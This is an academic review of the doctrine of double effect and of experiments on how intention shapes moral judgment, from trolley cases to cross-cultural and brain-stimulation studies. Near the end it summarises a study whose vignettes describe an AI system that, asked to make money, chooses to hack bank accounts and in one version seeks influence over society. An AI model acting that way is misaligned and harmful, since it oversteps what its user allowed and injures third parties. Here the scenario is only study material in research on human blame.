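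McMahan's argument works best against people, like Kamm, who think that killing is worse than letting die. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reject that distinction as well as the one based on intention. Kamm could also reply that shooting a man and standing by are visibly different ways of treating him, whereas the two pilots do the same thing to the children. So McMahan shows only that victims might have rights about intentions.

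### The trolley on a loop

Thomson's Loop case is a more direct challenge to double effect. The ordinary trolley case is Foot's runaway tram, but with a bystander instead of the driver deciding whether to turn it. In Loop, the side track curves back to the main line. The trolley would come round and kill the five from the other direction if the body of the one man on the side track did not stop it, so the bystander seems to need the trolley to hit him. Thomson thinks she may still turn it, because an extra stretch of track can't make a major moral difference, and Scanlon agrees. If they are right, a person may sometimes harm someone as a means.

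Kamm disputes that the bystander intends the man to be hit. She questions whether someone who acts only because the act will have a certain effect must intend that effect. Suppose a cook's stove produces a lot of smoke, but its heat starts an extractor fan. He would not use the stove without the fan, but he uses it to cook dinner, not to start the fan. Kamm calls her idea "triple effect" because it adds this kind of effect to those people intend and those they merely foresee. In Loop, the bystander turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five head-on. She does this only because the man's body will stop the trolley from looping back to them, but on Kamm's view she need not be aiming to hit him.

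McMahan thinks Michael Otsuka has decisively answered Kamm. He also rejects Thomson's verdict, because to him Loop seems almost the same as pushing a large man in front of the trolley. He supposes the bystander has turned the trolley and then discovers that she can free the man on the track before it reaches him. In the ordinary case, she would obviously have to free him. In Loop, freeing him means letting the five die, but McMahan thinks she must still do it. If so, it's hard to see why she was allowed to send the trolley towards him.

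This is also awkward for Kamm, since a bystander who keeps the man on the track seems to be using him. Kamm could say that refusing to free him is a separate act with a new intention. But the bystander was already relying on the trolley hitting him when she turned it.

### What both sides accept

Both sides allow that intention can affect permissibility. McMahan gives the contrived example of someone who has promised to do something only with a certain intention, and he thinks everyone would agree that she should keep the promise. Some consequentialists could also accept that a bad intention makes an act worse, if they think the world is worse when people act on bad intentions. McMahan therefore takes the dispute to be about a wide range of ordinary acts. Walen, in *Comments on Doug Husak* (2009), calls the claim that intention is completely irrelevant a straw man. Heuer (2015), in *Intentions,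 Permissibility and the Reasons for Which We Act*, adds that critics of double effect tend not to consider other ways in which intention might matter to permissibility.

Lillehammer summarises two roles that Scanlon himself leaves for intention, one of which is prediction. If a man breaks a promise in order to hurt someone, his intention can affect what is likely to happen next, and his victim has reason to worry about what else he will do.

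The other role is to give an act its meaning, which is what a person's willingness to do it for a particular reason signifies to that person and to others. Suppose a Mafioso pays for his dinner to show off, without caring what he owes the restaurant's owner. By paying, he does what he is required to do, but he shows the owner no respect.

An act's meaning can also affect whether it is permissible. A man who hopes to inherit from a rich relative may pretend to care about her health, and she may be generous to him because she believes him. Scanlon also describes someone who tells his troubles to an apparently sympathetic friend, unaware that the friend finds them ludicrous and plans to put them in a comic novel. The friend should not let him go on. In both cases, Scanlon says, the basic wrong is misleading people or taking advantage of their mistakes, and the intention matters only because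 it makes their trust mistaken. Even so, whether it is permissible to keep listening can depend on the friend's intention.

Lillehammer thinks intention sometimes matters more directly than this. He imagines someone who tells your friends, in front of you, that the judges threw you out of a talent competition in the first round. The remark is true and the news would have come out eventually, but the speaker makes it just to humiliate you. Scanlon could say that the speaker's intention marks him as a bully, or that he is exploiting your vulnerability. Lillehammer replies that the remark is wrong because it is deliberate humiliation, and that no deeper explanation is necessary. He thinks it would still be wrong if you were so used to this treatment that you no longer cared.

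The example is persuasive because the intention is part of what makes the remark an act of humiliation, much as it is part of an apology. But it is not enough to defend the traditional doctrine because, as Lillehammer points out, aiming at harm as an end might be specially wrong even if aiming at it as a means is no worse than foreseeing it. On that view, a pilot who bombs civilians simply to exterminate them would act impermissibly, but the terror bomber and the tactical bomber would still be judged alike.

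### What imagined cases can establish

Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, defends the view that intention is irrelevant to permissibility, but thinks most of the usual arguments for it fail. He rejects the arguments about choosing intentions, looking inward and encouraging others, as well as the charge that opponents confuse permissibility with blame. He thinks the best evidence for the view is that nobody has shown that intention matters in itself. McMahan, who believes intention does matter, admits that he might not make permissibility depend on it if he were designing morality from scratch. He keeps the idea because it offers a simple explanation of many firm beliefs, above all the belief that terrorism differs morally from just war.

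An imagined case can refute a general rule for anyone who accepts the verdict. Drug/Transplant, for example, refutes the rule that doctors may always let one patient die to save five. Showing why a verdict is correct is harder, because the cases being compared must differ only in the suspected cause, and many of these cases differ in other ways too. A case also has little force against people who reject the verdict. McMahan has never shared Thomson's judgment about Loop, and Thomson later changed her mind about the ordinary trolley case. She came to think that a bystander who would not give up her own life to save the five has no right to sacrifice the man on the side track.

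## Experiments on how people judge intended and unintended harm

Philosophers who argue from imagined cases usually rely on their own judgments, or on informal polls like the one Scanlon took about Drug/Transplant. Psychologists have asked thousands of people about similar cases, changing one detail at a time to see which ones affect the answers.

### Belief, desire and outcome

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, wrote eight versions of a story in which Jenny, a student in a sculpture class, welds pieces of metal while her partner holds one of them. Jenny either wants to burn her partner's hand or only wants to weld the metal. She either thinks that the heat will travel down the metal and burn the hand or thinks that it won't. The metal then either burns her partner or does no harm because the partner happens to let go. Cushman did the same with seven other settings, including a carnival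 and a dentist's office, and gave the stories to volunteers on a website. For each question, 160 people answered on a seven-point scale.

He then worked out how much of the variation in the average ratings came from each of the three factors:

| Question | Belief that harm would follow | Desire for harm | Whether harm followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
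| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

People who judged wrongness or permissibility attended almost entirely to Jenny's state of mind, while people who judged blame or punishment also cared whether she had burned anyone. The permissibility result is awkward for Thomson, who thinks that an agent's intention bears on her fault and not on whether she may act. But most of the effect on permissibility came from belief, and both of McMahan's bombers believe that the children will die. Thomson could accept the effect of belief if people were using "permissible" relative to what the agent believes. The effect of desire is harder for her to accept, because people gave different ratings to two Jennys with the same belief.

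Even so, this experiment doesn't test double effect. When Jenny wants to burn her partner, she has no further purpose, so the experiment compares malice with foresight. No version has her burn her partner's hand as a means to something else. Cushman also points out that readers may have inferred her desires from her beliefs. If she keeps welding when she expects to burn someone, she might seem not to mind.

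Cushman thinks that people make these judgments through two mental processes. In one, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an act and consider the mental state of the person who did it. To test this, he wrote stories in which the victim suffers the harm anyway, but from another cause. In one story, Jenny's partner lets go of the metal in time, then picks up a different piece and is burned by that. When Jenny meant harm, people blamed her less in this version than when nobody was hurt.

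The same thing happened in a story about two runners. Brown sprinkles poppy seeds on Smith's salad, sure that Smith has a fatal allergy to them, but Brown is mistaken. In one version Smith is fine, and in the other he dies because the salad already contained hazelnuts. Cushman asked 200 people about each version. When Smith was unharmed, 19.5% gave Brown no prison time, compared with 34.5% when the hazelnuts killed Smith. In a second sample of 100 people per version, the figures were 16% and 45%. Those who sent Brown to prison chose similar sentences in both versions.

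Cushman calls this "blame blocking". On his account, a death makes people look for its cause, and once they find the hazelnuts, many clear Brown without considering what he was trying to do. He cautions that the all-or-nothing pattern comes from a single pair of stories. The lighter verdict seems hard to defend, since Brown did the same thing with the same aim in both versions.

### Drunk drivers and moral luck

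Cushman introduces his experiments with two men who drink at the same bar and lose control of their cars on the same icy roads. Hal hits a tree and Peter kills a girl. In Massachusetts at the time, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck, because the men behaved alike and the results differed only by chance. Abelard would have considered them equally guilty, but ordinary people often judge such cases differently. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) list studies going back to 1975 in which adults' moral judgments depended partly on outcomes, sometimes even when nobody meant any harm.

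This has two possible explanations. People may believe that Peter deserves more because the girl died, or they may take her death as a sign that he was driving more carelessly than Hal. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on when intentions affect moral judgment, reports evidence for both. In a 2019 study by Kneer and Machery, people inferred more negligence when the harm was severe. They also chose harsher penalties for severe harm even after the researchers accounted for perceived negligence. Nobes and colleagues likewise found in 2023 that bad outcomes could affect judgments directly, especially judgments about punishment.

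Only the direct effect of outcomes on moral judgment shows that people believe in moral luck. In the indirect effect, people take a bad outcome as evidence that the conduct was careless. That inference may be reasonable in daily life, where careless drivers do have more accidents, but it is a mistake when participants have already been told that two people behaved identically. So some of the apparent support for moral luck probably comes from this inference.

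Children's judgments follow a similar pattern. According to Kupfer and colleagues, three-year-olds often blame accidental and deliberate harm equally. By four or five, children are less likely to call an accident naughty, but they continue to base punishment on outcomes until about seven. Outcomes become more important again between the ages of about 60 and 90, when people also infer more negligence. Cushman infers from the childhood pattern that the process concerned with causes develops first and never disappears. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that young children may understand intentions but think that people should be careful, since they judge an accident more harshly when it results from carelessness.

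Adults who are busy with a second task can still tell an accident from a deliberate harm, but they judge the accident more severely than they otherwise would. Their judgments of failed attempts do not change. Kupfer and colleagues warn that in nearly all of this research, the stories tell readers what the agent is thinking. Outside the laboratory, people have to work this out from ambiguous behaviour, so intentions may count for less.

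### Disrupting judgments with a magnet

The right temporoparietal junction, a brain region above and behind the right ear, is very active when people think about what others believe or intend. Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010), in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*, tested whether moral judgment depends on this region. They applied a magnetic field at the scalp to create weak currents that briefly interfere with nearby brain cells.

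In one experiment, volunteers received this stimulation for 25 minutes before judging a set of stories. In the other, they received half-second bursts as they judged. In one story, a man lets his girlfriend walk across a bridge he knows is unsafe, but she crosses unhurt. Volunteers rated failed attempts like this as more permissible after stimulation of the temporoparietal junction than of a nearby control site. The effect was modest. Rebecca Saxe, who led the research, says in MIT News' *Moral judgments can be altered ... by magnets* that the magnet does not completely reverse people's judgments but "just biases them".

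Earlier brain scans had shown only that this region is active during such judgments, but this study showed that interfering with it changes them. Later studies differ on which judgments change. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, also altered the role of beliefs, using a weak electric current instead of a magnet. But *Increasing the role of belief information in moral judgments by stimulating the right temporoparietal junction* reports that when a current made the region more excitable, participants blamed people less for accidents but did not change how they judged failed attempts. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, suggest that the region has more than one function and that different methods reveal different functions.

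Soutschek and Mattes (2025), in *Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior*, pooled 160 effects from 94 papers on stimulating the temporo-parietal junction and noted that there was still no consensus about which aspects of social behaviour it controls. In a newer experiment, *Rapid rTPJ-driven cortical interactions encode malicious intentions during implicit moral evaluation* (2026), 66 adults watched clips of deliberate harm, accidental harm and neutral actions while doing an unrelated attention task. The researchers sent single magnetic pulses into the region and recorded the brain's electrical response. Between about 20 and 65 milliseconds after a pulse, the response at the front of the brain was stronger for deliberate harm than for accidents. This suggests that the brain registers malice even when nobody has asked for a moral judgment. People with stronger responses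 to deliberate harm also judged more harshly, though this is only a correlation.

### Means, side effects and muscle

Most people would turn a runaway trolley onto a track with one man on it to save five, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Defenders of double effect often cite these judgments, because only the man on the footbridge is used as a means of saving the five. But the footbridge case also differs in that it involves pushing someone to his death.

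In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) separated the effects of physical contact, distance and what they call personal force, which is present when the agent's own muscles produce the force that hits the victim. They gave people in public places in New York and Boston one of four footbridge stories, in all of which the man's body stops the trolley. People judged pushing him with a pole to be about as bad as pushing him by hand. They judged dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch to be more acceptable than using the pole, and the distance between him and the person at the switch made no significant difference. A story about throwing a passenger out of an overloaded speedboat gave similar results. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 4 (permissible), pushing him out by hand scored 2.28 and pushing him with an oar 2.33, but accelerating so that he fell out scored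 3.3.

A second experiment varied intention as well, with 366 people each judging one of four cases:

- **Loop:** as in Thomson's case, a man's body stops the trolley on the side track.
- **Loop with a weight:** a heavy weight behind the man would stop the trolley anyway, so his death is a side effect.
- **Collision:** Joe runs across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and knocks a man off on the way.
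- **Push:** Joe has to push the man out of his way to reach the switch.

People rated the push as significantly less acceptable than each of the other cases, which they rated about equally. So intention seemed to matter only when combined with personal force. Greene and colleagues then reanalysed 19 dilemmas from an earlier study, in which intention had some effect by itself. With personal force, the average rating was 4.53 for harm as a side effect and 2.92 for harm as a means, on the same scale as the speedboat story. Without personal force, the averages were 4.25 for side effects and 3.58 for means.

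Greene and colleagues recognise that when Joe pushes the man, he needs him out of the way but does not need him to fall, let alone die. They add that someone could say the same of the ordinary footbridge case, where the agent needs only a heavy body in front of the trolley. This is the closeness problem again, so a strict defender of double effect could deny that the push is a case of intended harm.

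Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, combined 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. They included only studies about what someone should do, not those about blame. When different people judged the two kinds of case on a rating scale, they rated harm as a means 0.87 standard deviations worse than harm as a side effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.06. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers are spread.) But in many of these studies the agent touched the victim in the means case and not in the side-effect case. The gap was 0.99 in studies with this difference and 0.41 in those without it. When the same people judged both cases, the corresponding figures were 0.71 and 0.24. The smaller figures are better estimates of the effect of intention, since the larger ones partly measure people's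 dislike of harming someone by touching them.

Feltz and May found the same pattern in studies with yes-or-no answers. Without contact, the odds of approval were about 2.2 times as high when the harm was a side effect as when it was a means. With contact, the published odds ratio is 19.48, but this seems to be a misprint, because it lies far outside the confidence interval printed with it. The middle of that interval is about 7.

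Because the effect is so small, single studies can easily get different results. In 2007, Hauser and colleagues found that 56% of people approved of turning the trolley in Loop, and 72% approved when a heavy object behind the man would stop it. Zimmerman later found 89% approval for both cases. Greene and colleagues suspect that wording caused the earlier gap, because the Loop story had called the victim himself a "heavy object". Feltz and May think the difference is real and that the studies that didn't find it were too small.

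Cushman and Young (2011) suggest how the difference arises. They found that the distinction between means and side effects also influences non-moral judgments, and that it influences moral judgments mainly by affecting what people think the agent intended. But the distinction does not seem to matter in every case. In a series of studies by Feltz, people judged euthanasia the same way whether the death was a means or a foreseen side effect, and whether the patient had asked to die mattered most. Thomson and Kamm would have expected this. Young and Saxe (2011) found that intent plays different roles in different areas of morality, so results about trolleys may not apply to other kinds of wrong.

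### The chairman and the environment

All these experiments seem to assume that people first work out what someone intended and then judge him. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, found evidence that people sometimes judge first and then decide what was intended. He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman whose vice-president proposes a new programme that will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much money as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment is harmed. Some of the 78 read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

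Of those who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the help, 77% said that he had not helped it intentionally. Knobe then asked 42 people about a lieutenant who sends a squad up a hill, caring only about capturing it. When this moved the soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said that he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of danger, 70% said that he had not done so intentionally. On a scale from 0 to 6, the harmful officials received an average of 4.8 for blame, whereas the helpful ones received 1.4 for praise. (The helpful chairman is much like Kant's shopkeeper.)

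Scanlon's two senses of "intentionally" do not predict these answers. Both chairmen act intentionally in the wide sense, because both know what will happen, and neither does in the narrow sense, because the environment is not part of either man's reason for acting. The cases differ only in whether the side effect is good or bad. If people call the side effect intentional because it is bad, then someone who condemns an act because the harm was intentional may be reasoning in a circle, since calling the harm intentional may already depend on disapproving of it.

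Knobe thinks that the asymmetry in blame and praise may explain the asymmetry in the use of "intentionally". Adams and Steadman accept his findings but doubt whether the way people use this word reveals their concept of intentional action. Saying that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally sounds like excusing him, and people may say "intentionally" just to avoid that. If so, their concept of intentional action could still be morally neutral.

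In *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, Machery (2008) gives an explanation that does not involve morality. The harm is a cost that the chairman accepts in return for profit, and people tend to regard the costs someone knowingly accepts as intentional. The help is not a cost to him. Machery's explanation resembles Rozeboom's view that the tactical bomber decides on the children's deaths without intending them. It would also restore the usual order of judgment, since people could recognise a cost, and so regard it as intentional, before deciding whether it was wrong to accept it.

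Machery's explanation may well be right about the chairman, but other studies suggest that disapproval affects how people judge others' states of mind. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment by Alicke in which a speeding driver causes an accident. People thought him more reckless or selfish if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. In another study, when strong political partisans in the United States learned that someone had broken a rule by accident or for a good reason, they reduced their blame less if the person was on the other side. Knobe and a co-author argue in *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008) that moral judgments can even affect what people identify as the cause of an event.

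The chairman result has held up well. *The Knobe Effect*, a survey of the early research, cites replications with other stories, in other cultures and among children. But the result does not show that people ignore the difference between means and side effects. Feltz and May considered whether the Knobe effect might explain the failed trolley replications, since people might see a bad side effect as intentional and so treat it like a means. They rejected this explanation because people would then have condemned both cases, but participants approved of both. Several studies have also found that people consider a side effect less intentional than a means. People more readily call the side effect intentional in the chairman's case than in the trolley switch case, which is not surprising, since the chairman says he doesn't care about the harm, while the person at the switch is trying to save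 five lives.

### From how people judge to how they should judge

These experiments show how people judge, but people can judge badly, as they apparently did when they treated Brown leniently because of the hazelnuts. Philosophers who want to draw a moral conclusion from the results need a further argument, and there are two main kinds.

One is a debunking argument, which tries to show that an intuition is a response to something irrelevant. Greene and colleagues raise this challenge for people who accept double effect because it seems right. They ask whether defenders will accept the doctrine's "shotgun marriage to a normatively ugly bride", meaning a doctrine of personal force, if intended harm seems much worse only when the agent uses his muscles. Hardly anyone thinks it is morally better to kill a man with a trapdoor than with a pole. So perhaps the strong feeling about the footbridge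 case is mostly a reaction to violence, and philosophers have mistaken it for support for a principle about intentions.

This is a serious problem for arguments that rely on the footbridge. It is less serious for double effect as a whole, partly because some effect of intention remains when nobody touches anyone. Personal force can't explain people's verdict on Scanlon's Drug/Transplant case, where the doctors only withhold a drug, though Scanlon doesn't think intention explains it either. The debunking argument also assumes that personal force is morally irrelevant, which is plausible but is a moral judgment that no experiment could establish.

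Feltz and May describe a possible reply, that physical contact might just help people notice that the victim is a means. In the same way, someone must have her eyes open to see that an object is red, but her open eyes don't make it red. Feltz and May point out that this reply would require defenders of double effect to revise their views, since defenders do not usually suggest that the distinction is hard to notice. Another possibility is that people differ in how much they care about the distinction. If half of them cared a great deal and half did not care at all, the average would be a moderate effect like those in the studies, and double effect would express a conviction that only some people have.

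The other kind of argument is that people respond to intentions because intentions provide real information. Kupfer and colleagues think that people look for information about a wrongdoer's mind when the benefits, such as accuracy and better future cooperation, outweigh the effort and social risk. On this view, it makes sense to care about the difference between the two bombers, because the terror bomber would have reason to try again if the children survived. But this mainly supports using intentions to predict behaviour and judge character. In a 2013 study by Uhlmann and colleagues, people thought badly of someone who wanted to kill one person to save others, even when they judged the killing itself to be right. Thomson and Scanlon make the same distinction between the act and the agent.

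To support double effect, the argument would have to show that people are also detecting something about what an agent is permitted to do. Cushman and Young's results help a little, because they suggest that the distinction between means and side effects comes from a general understanding of action and not just from moral disgust. But people would need that understanding to make sense of one another's plans even if intentions made no difference to whether an act is permissible.

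## Comparisons across societies, philosophers and machines

Psychologists have done most of their research on intention and moral judgment in rich Western countries, so their results may reflect local habits. They have also mostly asked ordinary people to judge other people. Intention might matter more or less when the judges come from other societies or have studied ethics, or when a machine is judging or being judged.

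### Ten societies

In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues told the same stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies, such as the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, and the Himba, who herd cattle in Namibia. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

In the stories, a man hits someone, steals a bag, poisons a well or eats forbidden food. In some versions, listeners were told whether he acted on purpose or by accident. Other versions left this out and gave him a reason to do it or not to, such as the bag's contents being expensive or worthless. Listeners rated how bad the act was, whether he should be punished, and what others would think of him. Both kinds of information had similar effects, so the researchers combined them.

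Overall, signs of intent made the odds of a rating one step harsher on a five-point scale about five times as high. The odds were 20 times as high for theft, 7 times for poisoning and only 1.5 times for the food taboo, where the effect fell just short of statistical significance. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji, and the Hadza gave it little or no weight in some of the most harmful cases.

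In a second set of stories, a man hits someone deliberately but for different reasons. People in every society accepted self-defence and the need to reach a bucket to put out a fire as excuses. In Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, people were much more lenient towards a man who joined in a fight without realising that it was only play, but Yasawans were not. No society was more lenient towards a man who hit a weak person because he sincerely believed that toughening people up was praiseworthy. This suggests that few people would excuse Abelard's persecutor, who sincerely believed he was doing right.

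Dan Sperber, an anthropologist, doubts that these numbers are comparable. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, published by Cognition and Culture, he points out that notions like "bad person" and "on purpose" may differ between cultures. The Yasawans rated every act in the first set of stories about equally mildly, and he suspects they may have thought it proper to keep pointing to the middle of the scale. The theft also takes place among strangers, whereas nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else. Barrett replied that differences in interpretation might explain some or even all of the variation, but that the data were worth having before anyone could explain them.

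Pointing to the middle can't be the whole explanation, because the same islanders did distinguish between reasons for hitting someone. Barrett and Saxe (2021) also describe later evidence from McNamara and colleagues in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harms more harshly than Indo-Fijians or North Americans did. But prompting people to focus on a character's thoughts changed the Yasawans' answers more than other people's, so Yasawans may not attend to thoughts by default.

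Barrett and Saxe argue that no known society ignores intentions altogether. Their best example is Madagascar, where many people believe that incest causes crops to fail and children to die even if the couple did not know they were related. Yet the same people distinguish sharply between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident, which calls for an apology and repayment, and breaking it on purpose, which leads to a village assembly and punitive damages. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, argue that blame is only one of two issues people consider at once when they think about incest. A Malagasy villager could therefore agree with Abelard that twins who marry in ignorance are blameless and still fear that the crops will fail.

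In the 2016 data, the weight of intention varied about as much between kinds of wrongdoing as between societies, which supports Barrett and Saxe. They also cite a figure about twice as large, but it adds little to their case because it measures how harshly each society judges each wrong, regardless of intention. Their better argument is that people who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put anything in a shared well. If so, they condemn the accidental poisoner for carelessness, and they may care as much about his state of mind as Californians do but expect more caution.

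These stories mostly contrast deliberate acts with accidents. Neither of McMahan's bombers kills the children by accident, so the study can't show whether people in these societies distinguish a means from a side effect. The three ratings also rose and fell together, which makes it hard to look for the difference Cushman found between wrongness and blame.

### Trolleys in more than forty countries

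Trolley cases come closer to testing double effect. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) used a website to ask visitors what a man beside the tracks should do, and about 70,000 answered. Averaged across countries, 81% said he should turn the trolley in the ordinary case, 72% said he should turn it in Loop, and 51% said he should push another man off the footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

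The nine-point drop from the ordinary case to Loop is more useful for testing double effect, because nobody touches the victim in either case. Kamm, however, would say that even in Loop the bystander need not intend the man to be hit. The 21-point drop from Loop to the footbridge also reflects the push. Across countries with many participants, the difference between the ordinary case and Loop was fairly constant, while the difference between Loop and the footbridge varied a lot.

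People's willingness to sacrifice anyone at all also varied by country. Acceptance was lower in places where people find it hard to replace old friends and partners with new ones. The correlation between ease of forming new relationships and acceptance was 0.67 for the ordinary case and 0.64 for the footbridge. Awad and colleagues suggest that this is because people tend to distrust those who endorse such sacrifices, and losing someone's trust is worse where relationships are hard to replace. If they are right, some of these answers may reflect what people think is safe to say.

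Awad and colleagues think such a widespread pattern probably comes from basic mental processes, though *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* points out that they offer no evidence for this. Their participants were also volunteers on a popular website, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble their neighbours.

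Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments of Greene and colleagues in 45 countries. Personal force made killing less acceptable in all the cultural groups. They also confirmed that intention strengthened this effect in Western countries, but the evidence from Eastern and Southern countries was inconclusive, and the result depended on which participants they excluded. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016), a smaller online study, found that both Russians and people from the United States, Britain and Canada judged harm as a means to be less permissible than harm as a side effect.

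### Philosophers and the order of the cases

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers conducted among professional philosophers, 63% favoured turning the trolley and 13% were against it. In the footbridge case, 22% favoured pushing the man and 56% were against it. The rest did not choose a side, for example because they were undecided. Among those who chose a side, about 83% favoured turning the trolley and about 28% favoured pushing the man.

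Philosophers seem to judge the first case much as Awad's volunteers did, but they are far more reluctant to push the man in the second. The comparison is rough because the volunteers had to choose and were unusually young. The figures also don't show how many philosophers accept double effect, because someone can refuse to push the man on the grounds that he has a right not to be attacked, and still agree with Thomson that intentions don't affect whether an act is permissible.

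*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012) reports a more troubling result for arguments from imagined cases. Professional philosophers and two comparison groups judged pairs of cases in different orders. People who judged the footbridge case first were more likely to treat the switch case the same way, and this effect was about as large among philosophers as in the other groups. The order also affected whether the philosophers later endorsed general principles, including double effect. In a 2015 study, the researchers made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case, but the order still affected their judgments. The effect was just as large among philosophers who said that they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion beforehand.

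Defenders of double effect often present the principle as an explanation of firm convictions. If some experts accept or reject it depending on which story they read first, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than it seems. An order effect does not show which answer is wrong, however, and many philosophers would presumably refuse to push someone whichever story they read first.

### When a machine does the harm

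People may also judge humans and machines by different standards. César Hidalgo and colleagues ran more than 80 experiments in which people judged the same kinds of event caused by either a human or a machine. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) summarise the finding that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions.

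To find out why, they gave 625 people in Britain nine stories about Alice. In one, Alice is digging up a building site and goes through a grave without noticing. In another, Alice sets salaries and gives women smaller raises. Some participants read that Alice was human and others that Alice was a machine. They rated how harmful, intentional and wrong each action was, and the researchers worked out how the first two ratings predicted the third. With wrongness (W), harm (H) and intention (I) each running from 0 to 1, the equations were:

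- **Human:** W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI
- **Machine:** W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI

The last term is the extra wrongness people see when harm and intention occur together. For a very harmful accident (H = 1, I = 0), the predicted wrongness is about 0.37 for a human and 0.53 for a machine. If the same harm is fully intentional, the figures are 0.96 and 0.91. People therefore judge machines more harshly than humans for accidents and slightly less harshly for deliberate harm. Intention still matters a good deal to how people judge machines, whether or not machines really have intentions.

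The researchers also varied whether they described the machine as more or less capable of planning and acting, which they call agency, and as more or less capable of feeling. Describing it as having more agency brought judgments of it closer to judgments of a human, reducing the distance between the two equations by more than half. Descriptions of feeling had no reliable effect.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agency makes people give less weight to harm and more to intention. The claim about harm has better support. To reach the claim about intention, they dropped a term that was significant in only one of their two analyses. In that analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, describing the machine as more of an agent reduces the weight of intention unless the harm is severe. Relying on participants' own ratings of intention is also a problem, because disapproval may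 raise them, as it seems to in the case of Knobe's chairman.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, avoided this problem by stating in the story who chose what. In their first experiment, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides to do it by hacking bank accounts. Fifty people rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. They also judged the AI to be more of a cause of the losses and better able to foresee them.

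Later experiments changed who chose the hacking, and then swapped the human and the AI. The average blame ratings were:

| What happens | The one who gives the instruction | The one who hacks |
|---|---|---|
| User tells AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 |
| AI tells person to hack accounts | 57 | 87 |
| User asks AI for money, and AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI asks person for money, and person decides to hack | 26 | 94 |

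The AI hacked bank accounts in both stories, but its blame rating rose from 47 to 74 when it chose the means itself, so people were not judging it by the outcome alone. In another version, the AI also chose the end, seeking money to gain influence over society. Its blame rating barely changed, at about 73, so people seem to have cared mostly about who chose the harmful means.

People still blamed a human more than an AI in the same role. They were far more willing to excuse an AI than a person for following orders, perhaps because they assumed a person could refuse. When another experiment added a developer who had skipped safety tests, people blamed the user less but judged the AI about the same.

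The contrast between the AI and the user does not isolate the effect of intention, because the AI not only chose the crime but also committed it, broke the law and came last in the chain of events, while the user had only asked for money. When participants explained their answers, 26% of the responses mentioned intent or foresight, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned the breaking of norms. All the participants came from Britain and the United States. What they meant by blaming an AI is also unclear, since a rating of 78 out of 100 could reflect anything from moral anger to the belief that the system is defective.

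### Language models as judges

Some researchers now use language models as stand-ins for human participants, which makes sense only if the models respond as people do. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) tested five models on a story that two groups of people had already judged. In the story, a doctor learns of fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The participants rated the doctor's character and possible motives on a six-point scale.

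Models and people mostly gave similar ratings of the doctor's character. Both rated the doctor more favorably for reporting the fraud, and generally gave the highest ratings for telling the hospital or the regulator. Their ratings of the doctor's motives differed. In the comparison with the first human group, reporting the fraud did not change people's ratings of how much the doctor wanted to help others, but it raised the models' ratings by 0.65 to 3.52 points. Reporting also raised people's ratings of the doctor's hostility by 0.66 points, while the models' hostility ratings changed little or inconsistently.

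A model can therefore give the same verdict as people but rate the agent's motives differently, which matters to anyone using models to study moral worth or blame. The experiment can't show how people or models reached their verdicts, because each participant rated motives and character together. Four of the five models gave perceived hostility less weight than people did when judging character, but this finding is only correlational. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also well behind the best available by the time the study appeared.

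Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested what ten models choose to do in *CORDA*, a set of 90 moral dilemmas. All ten turned the trolley in more than 90% of runs. On the footbridge, nine of the ten refused to push the man in more than half of their runs, even when instructed to put minimising human harm first. The models also resisted throwing someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat and killing a healthy patient for his organs, though each act would have saved five people.

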